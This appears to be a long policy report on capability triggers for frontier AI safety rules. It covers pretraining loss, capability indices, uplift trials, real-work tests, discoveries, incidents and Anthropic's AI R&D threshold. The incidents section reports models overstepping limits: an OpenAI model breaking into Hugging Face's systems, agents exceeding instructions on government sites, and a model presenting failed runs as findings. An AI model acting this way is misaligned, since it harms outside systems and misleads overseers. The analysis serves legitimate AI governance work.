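
### Pretraining loss

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model does this on text it hasn't seen:

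loss = − average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If a model always gave the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity".

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this as a measure that developers could share and use in safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

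METR's analysis of the series, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found a sharp bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone for crossing a limit is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A perplexity limit would have several advantages as a capability trigger. Testers can always find new text, nobody has to time people doing tasks, and the developer can measure perplexity during training, before anyone has used the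 model.

But loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, and they became much more capable. A trigger based on loss would have missed nearly all of this progress.

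Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same held at the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, since companies under a limit would have more reason to improve their models in other ways.

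Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another's splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.75. The second model looks better per token, but its total loss is 187.5 against 180, so it predicts the passage slightly worse. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a naive comparison would favour Anthropic's models in this way, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Anthropic would then seem to reach a shared limit earlier than it really did.

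Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov used a similar measure. The companies would still need to use the same text, but OpenAI's sample comes from its private code. Ivanov's main result for open models changed little whether the text was code, web pages or something else, so an outside evaluator could probably assemble a suitable sample.

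A developer might also raise its model's loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. An inspector would notice something that crude, but subtler versions might work.

Even an honest, comparable figure wouldn't show what level of loss is dangerous. Pachocki doesn't know what capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. Nobody knows how low the loss on a given body of text can go, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki accepts that tiny reductions near this floor could bring very large gains in intelligence, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the proposal. For now, loss is more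 useful as a reason to start a review. For example, a developer could fully test any model whose base version has a lower loss than every base model it has already tested.

### Capability without a scale

Lewis objects to treating any of these measures as a scale of capability. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, each unit represents the same amount. To say that one thing is twice another, a scale also needs a true zero. Lewis argues that AI capability has neither equal units nor a true zero. A test measures performance on that test, and the same gain in score could reflect a large gain in the capability people care about in one part of the range and a small gain in another.

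The size of a capability gain depends on the scale used to measure it, and METR's data don't show which scale is right. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability rises in proportion to the horizon, the gain between them was larger than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is only 1.3 doublings. Lewis calculates that each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points on METR's tasks, which makes the gain about eight points.

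Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of AI time horizons can represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

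The units of the ECI come from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention. Other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores about as well and would space the models differently. The gain of 0.70 units between 98% and 99% therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

This matters most for claims about speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models than among earlier models. Lewis suspects that the tests caused some of the measured acceleration. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them cover the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that newer models excel at. METR's trend bends at about the point where the tasks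 become longer than a few seconds. Lewis calls this explanation "far from conclusive", but if it is even partly right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

The objection does the most damage to triggers based on rates or multiples:

| Trigger | What it assumes | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores above a named reference model on the same tests | Order | Yes, if the gap is larger than the error |
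| The model is among the five highest-scoring | Order | Yes, but five models always qualify, however safe they are |
| The model's horizon is above 40 hours on a named set of tasks | Order, and sound human times | Yes, as a level on that set |
| The model gained more than 10 index points in a year | Equal intervals | No |
| Progress is twice as fast as last year | Equal intervals | No |
| The model is twice as capable as its predecessor | A true zero | No |

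Stretching a capability scale doesn't change how models rank on it. If model A is above model B, it stays above B whether the scale shows minutes, doublings or index points. But the size of the gap between them can change with the scale, and so can the speed at which one model overtook another. The 1.9-fold acceleration in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) could also depend on the choice of scale because it is based on index scores.

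Rates are still useful for forecasting when a model will reach a fixed level. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in about seven and a half months. That forecast depends on the trend continuing, but not on each doubling representing the same gain in capability. A developer could use it to decide when to start preparing safeguards, while keeping the trigger itself at a fixed level.

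A general score is probably most useful for checking whether a new model has passed a reference model, because people may already know a lot about the reference model. If experts have spent months studying it and found that it needs certain safeguards, a new model that scores higher deserves at least the same scrutiny. The comparison can still go wrong if the two scores are close or if someone changes the mix of tests, which can reverse the models' order.

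### Specialised models

A model that scores below the reference may still be more dangerous in one field. Suppose an index contains ten tests with equal difficulty and slopes of 1, and an ordinary model scores 50% on all of them. A developer then trains a version of the model on biology, and this version scores 95% on the one biology test and 50% on the rest. Its capability rises by 2.9 units on the biology test but by only 0.18 units overall, because overall capability is the single number that best fits all ten results.

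The other two measures could miss it as well. METR's original tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a biology model could improve greatly without lengthening its time horizon. OpenAI measures loss on code, which could miss the same improvement. METR's tasks would make a model specialized in hacking somewhat easier to detect, but weak results on the other tasks could offset its gains in cybersecurity.

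A drafter concerned about biological weapons or cyberattacks therefore needs a separate trigger for each field, even if a general score determines which models get the first review. The same method can produce a narrower index. Epoch built one from mathematics questions alone, and evaluators could do the same for virology or hacking. They would need several tests in each field that still separate the leading models, and in cybersecurity they would first have to replace the tests that saturated during 2026.

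## Using trials, real work and incidents as evidence

A virology test measures how well a model answers questions about viruses, but a drafter worried about weapons wants to know what a novice could do with the model's help. Leading models now pass most such tests, so the scores are little help in answering that question. A drafter can look instead at trials with real people, ordinary jobs, new discoveries, and incidents in which a model has already done something it shouldn't have. Most of this evidence is closer to the harm than a test score is, but it usually arrives later, and a developer can distort it in other ways.

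### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit the kind of people they are worried about, decide at random who gets the AI, set everyone the same task and compare the success rates. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than those who don't. If the groups are large enough, random assignment roughly balances these differences, and the remaining gap in success rates is probably due to the AI.

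*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Nobody taught either group how to do them. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

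The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial could not have settled whether the models had reached a trigger set at a doubling of the success rate, though it does count against a tripling.

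The interval is so wide mainly because hardly anyone succeeded. A task that nearly everyone fails separates the groups as poorly as a saturated one that nearly everyone passes. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

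The easier parts of the trial were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

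AI helped novices much more on computer-based questions than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and on the Virology Capabilities Test novices with AI scored more than five times as high as those without it. A trigger based on such questions could easily have fired even though the laboratory result gave no clear reason for it to. The difference may be partly because laboratory work depends on the hands and eyes. Both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

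A developer who wants to find no uplift can choose very hard tasks, recruit few people and give them little practice with the model. Registering the main outcome in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, prevents some of this. They still lowered the success level for one task after the experiment, though before they knew who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. A rule that relies on trials should specify the smallest uplift a trial must be able to detect, and should treat an inconclusive result as a failure to rule out the danger, because otherwise developers would be most likely to avoid an obligation by running the cheapest trial.

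### When people won't work without the AI

Trials can also measure whether AI speeds up software work, which matters for triggers about AI research. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list a total of 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mostly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want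 to do without AI.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them. The true saving is 20 hours in 100, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 5 hours in 70 across the remaining seven tasks, or about 7%.

This flaw is especially bad for a trigger because it grows with the capability the trigger is meant to detect. As the AI becomes more useful, people hold back more tasks, and the trial becomes more likely to miss a large effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same assigned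 task. Surveys are quicker, but METR's staff, who knew how far people had misjudged their own speed, reported smaller gains than any other group in its survey (METR, 2026).

### Results that arrive after the model is obsolete

The biology trial began on 26 June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. As newer models came out, the researchers gave participants access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. They published the results in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons will more than quadruple between the start of a similar trial and the publication of its results.

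Delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial finds that a model greatly helps novices, the finding stays useful because a stronger successor very likely helps them too. But a finding of little help applies only to models that are no more capable than the one tested, and the developer may no longer sell those. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

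A trial is therefore a poor trigger for an individual release, but it can show what scores on a cheaper test mean. Suppose a laboratory trial finds substantial uplift from a model that scores 60% on a troubleshooting test. The developer can then treat any later model that scores 60% or more as dangerous without waiting for another trial. A lower score is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the model might still be better at teaching a novice.

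### Doing a real job

Some evaluators give models work that an organisation needs anyway and judge the results as they would an employee's. Epoch AI does this with tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics, planning research and running pilot experiments. Because the tasks recur, Epoch can give the same ones to several models, which a company can't easily do with a one-off project.

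In November 2026, Epoch's Kelly Hong reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Graders scored the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's capability index. A trigger based on the index would have missed this difference. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings.

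The percentages give the share of a grading checklist that the work satisfied, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only at 100%. If a model had an independent 82% chance of satisfying each item on a 20-item checklist, it would complete the whole task only about 2% of the time. A drafter should therefore define the trigger by the share of tasks a model completes acceptably, since the average checklist score could rise a lot before that share increased.

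*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counted six models and 11 tasks in the previous round, in October. One of the mistakes would have been serious in real research. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for an experiment too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), benchmark scores don't reveal such weaknesses because benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and because developers sometimes train models for the test.

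Public scores on office work may already show some of that training. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, compares models on an open set of tasks from 44 occupations and on its own extended set. All five leading models it lists scored at least 13 points lower on the extended set. Harder tasks alone could explain the drop, but the models' ranking also changed. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the open set (78.6%) and highest on the extended set (65.3%). This is roughly what one would expect if the other developers had tuned their models more closely to the open tasks, though a difference in subject matter could also explain it.

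Models still fail real-work tests, so these tests can rule out some capabilities that saturated benchmarks no longer can. But they rule out only a fairly narrow set. A model that can't replace a researcher may still help one work much faster, if correcting its draft takes less time than writing one. Attackers can also tolerate sloppy work that an employer would reject.

These tests will go out of date as well. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a faster change in freelance projects, where human judges compare a model's work with a paid professional's. The best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8% by July 2026.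 An organisation can keep replacing old tasks with current ones, but it needs staff who know the work well enough to grade each new set. A developer testing its own model needs outside graders, because otherwise its staff would decide whether the company faces an obligation.

### Unsolved problems and first-time results

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found. If it breaks a cipher that experts had failed to break, contamination is a much less plausible explanation than it is for a high test score, although somebody may have found the answer and kept it private. Each such problem can provide this evidence only once, because after the solution is published, the next model's training data may include it, or at least the fact that the problem can be solved.

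A result from July 2026 is a good candidate for a cyber trigger. HAWK was a proposed American standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove a message or website is authentic, and was designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, but its designers still withdrew it, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

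The model had some help from an Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but not in this branch of cryptography. The researcher advised it on matters such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. The search, development and checking took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. A criminal group could find that much money, and it wouldn't need a specialist in this branch to give the advice.

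A rule can't use the HAWK result again, so it has to describe a class of results. For example, a developer might have to begin a full cyber review if a model, for less than $1 million and without technical ideas from a specialist, finds a working attack on any system that independent experts have examined publicly for at least a year. The HAWK result would have met that description. People could disagree about whether a specialist contributed technical ideas, so the developer should keep a complete record of what people told the model.

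The word "working" matters because some results take a long time to check. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key. Mythos Preview also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack is far too large to run. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct, so a trigger that waited for such checking could fire nearly a month late.

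The AES work also shows how a developer could miss a capability by giving up early. In its first runs, the model responded that improving on the existing attacks was impossible and made no attempt. It succeeded only after the researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. A model may have made no discoveries because nobody kept prompting it, and a developer who wants to avoid the trigger can choose not to look. A rule could address this by requiring the developer to spend a set sum, perhaps the $100,000 that the HAWK work cost, testing each new model on a changing list of targets.

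Even then, discoveries come at unpredictable times. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, about two months after publishing the model's system card, so it couldn't have used the result in its original release decision. A repeatable test can provide evidence between discoveries. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that Anthropic and several universities released eight days before the HAWK result. Five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier, so that tier is already near saturation. In the second tier, they broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes.

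### Incidents

An incident happens in the real world, so no one has to argue about whether test conditions resemble it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, demonstrating an ability OpenAI had underestimated. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use internet tools. It then decided one workload at a time what could resume.

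The two-week pause in August was a response both to this incident and to a capability trigger, the early evidence about Astra. Many Astra workloads were still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August.

Events alone prompted the next pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the news came just after OpenAI had disclosed other incidents. Over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. In one case, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. They don't appear to have disclosed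 any non-public information.

These incidents gave warning while little harm had occurred and the company could still change its safeguards. But OpenAI disclosed them weeks or months after they happened, so outsiders could not have acted on them earlier. The evaluator Transluce separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. State reporting deadlines don't help when the developer hasn't noticed an incident.

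The number of incidents a company records depends heavily on how hard it looks. Suppose a company monitors 40% of its AI activity and its models break the rules 100 times in a year. Its staff will see about 40 cases. If it monitors 90% the next year and the models break the rules only 50 times, staff will see about 45. Violations have halved, but the recorded count has risen slightly. OpenAI is in a similar position. Before the Hugging Face break-in, its monitoring didn't cover every run that used tools, and the company has since expanded that monitoring.

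Incident counts also depend on what is labelled an incident. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for the HAWK research, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), although the work compromised no production system. A trigger set at, say, five incidents a year would depend on whether published research like this is counted. A drafter would do better to name the events that matter, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, and let a single one start a review.

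If every incident automatically halted training, staff would have a strong reason not to record incidents. A rule can weaken that reason by requiring little after a minor incident that the company reports promptly and much more after one that it conceals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes a related proposal that developers should have structured safety documentation, including investigations of misalignment incidents, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A minor incident would then affect the next decision to train without halting all training.

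OpenAI's September pause also had no clear end condition. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the decision to its own judgment. Three days before training restarted, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Nobody outside the company could check what that bar was. An incident trigger should specify in advance who investigates, what they must find out and which safeguards have to work before the model runs again.

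An incident is strong enough evidence to justify an immediate pause, while a discovery or a good result on real work is better suited to starting a review. Trials are too slow for either purpose and are mainly useful for showing which results from cheaper tests deserve concern.

| Evidence | Closeness to harm | Delay | Cost | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Close for misuse, if the task is a fair stand-in | Almost eight months from start to publication in the biology trial | High: about 22,600 hours of participants' time in the biology trial | Moderate: advance registration helps, but a small or very hard trial can hide uplift |
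| Real work | Close for AI research, distant for weapons | Probably weeks | Moderate: experts have to grade each result | Good if the tasks are private and outsiders grade them |
| First-time result | Moderate: shows the ability, sometimes on a system nobody uses | Unpredictable, plus up to a month of checking | About $100,000 for HAWK | Hard to fake, but easy to avoid by not looking |
| Incident | Closest | After the event, and often weeks more before disclosure | Monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers, and the harm may be costly | Weak unless outsiders can detect incidents or inspect the records |

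## Triggering on the pace of AI research: Anthropic's threshold, 2024 to 2026

AI that speeds up AI research is harder to detect from a laboratory trial or a break-in, because these show what particular models did, while the danger is how quickly a company's models improve from one to the next. Anthropic wrote a trigger for it in October 2024, changed the wording four times and declared the threshold met in November 2026.

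### Five wordings in 21 months

Under the first version of the threshold, a model qualified if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The second would be a much bigger change than the first, and in March 2025 Anthropic split them into two levels.

When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it put both ideas back into one threshold and compared AI with large teams instead of a junior researcher. The new threshold was AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic clarified the wording in April and revised it again in July, saying that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

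A tester could at least have tried to check the 2024 wording about an entry-level researcher by giving a model that person's work, but nobody can run a comparable test for the work of a large, top-tier team. Under the July version, the threshold depends on the pace of progress instead of on testing a single model for acceleration.

### The July test

Anthropic now considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

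- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computation or generally higher productivity.
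- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. Anthropic gives an example in effective compute:

baseline year: 3 (computation) × 3 (algorithms) = 9-fold

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

Doubling the 9 would put the trigger at 18-fold, only about 1.3 times the baseline rate. Anthropic also warns that doubling the rate of progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. If computation still grew threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the other 27-fold, which would take three years at the old pace. A company could also reach 81-fold by using 27 times as much computation while its algorithms improved no faster than before, so the condition about causes is needed to exclude that case.

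Applying the test requires estimating how fast models are improving and how fast they would have improved without AI's help, then explaining why the two rates differ. Of these, only the actual rate of improvement can be observed almost directly.

### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic turned to this kind of evidence after its task tests stopped being informative. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of machine-learning problems. It scored 0.613 on another set, where a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

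Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which 16 technical staff judged whether the model had a better-than-even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it did. Staff said that the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of the productivity gain ran from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The range is so wide that they were probably not all estimating the same thing.

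METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%. Anthropic went back to the five people who had at first given a different answer, which could have pushed them towards less alarming replies. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that their answers would help decide whether the next level of safeguards applied.

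METR's more basic objection, which a better survey would not have resolved, was that Anthropic treated the absence of full automation as enough to call the risk low. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might speed up enormously even while people still chose the research direction. The doubling test in the July policy covers that case.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It sent Anthropic the finished review on 27 April, 20 days after Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover.

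In the February report, Anthropic also made an early attempt to measure pace by estimating how much more computation each older model would have needed to match its successor. Its best estimate, in which it had low confidence, was that progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year. METR later found that progress had been nearly twice as fast since October 2025. If METR is right, Anthropic's estimate missed an acceleration that had begun four months earlier.

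### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the new test took effect. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true factor could plausibly be above two.

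METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore literally correct, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

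### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

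Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public can therefore check only the weaker part of the argument.

That part uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, and two other writers show how much they depend on which models one counts and what shape of trend one draws:

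| Choice of data or method | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Without the latest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| A one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, then a steeper trend | 1.63, plus the jump |

The figure of 1.7 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares METR's result with an earlier Anthropic system card. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Outsiders who see only released models would thus have underestimated the pace. The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph on the assumption that Mythos, a larger family of models, brought a sudden jump of its own. METR argues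 against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump combined with a steeper trend fits the data quite well.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

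METR's central estimate was 1.9, so a rule that used it to test for a doubling would not have fired. A rule that used the upper end of the interval would have. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which to use. The baseline is also uncertain, because the policy requires a comparison with progress made without significant help from AI, and some of METR's comparison period falls in 2025, when Claude was already running code for Anthropic's engineers. If that help had raised the earlier pace by even 10%, then 1.9 times the measured baseline would be about 2.1 times the unassisted one. The ratio also depends on the index's units, which are partly a matter of convention.

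### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of the figure and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of model improvement rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

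But Anthropic also uses computation to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them proportionally more of it. One model of the relationship is:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI raises effective research labour 1.9-fold and the company increases research compute by the same factor, progress also becomes 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it only 1.42 times as fast, so AI accounts for less than half the gain. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50% and concludes that regulators should consider limiting research compute.

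This probably doesn't change whether the threshold has been met. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible, and nearly half would count. The company also bought the extra computation because AI had made its researchers more productive, so one could credit AI with that too.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, offers a more troublesome rival explanation. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic each got the same one-off benefit from training models to reason at length, and Anthropic got it later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models rose similarly about a year later.

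If so, the proper baseline for Anthropic might be OpenAI's pace after 2024, and Anthropic's progress would not be double that. The last condition would fail too, since a one-off benefit gives no reason to expect further acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line at the new rate, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

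### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. An amended filing also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's study appeared, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met.

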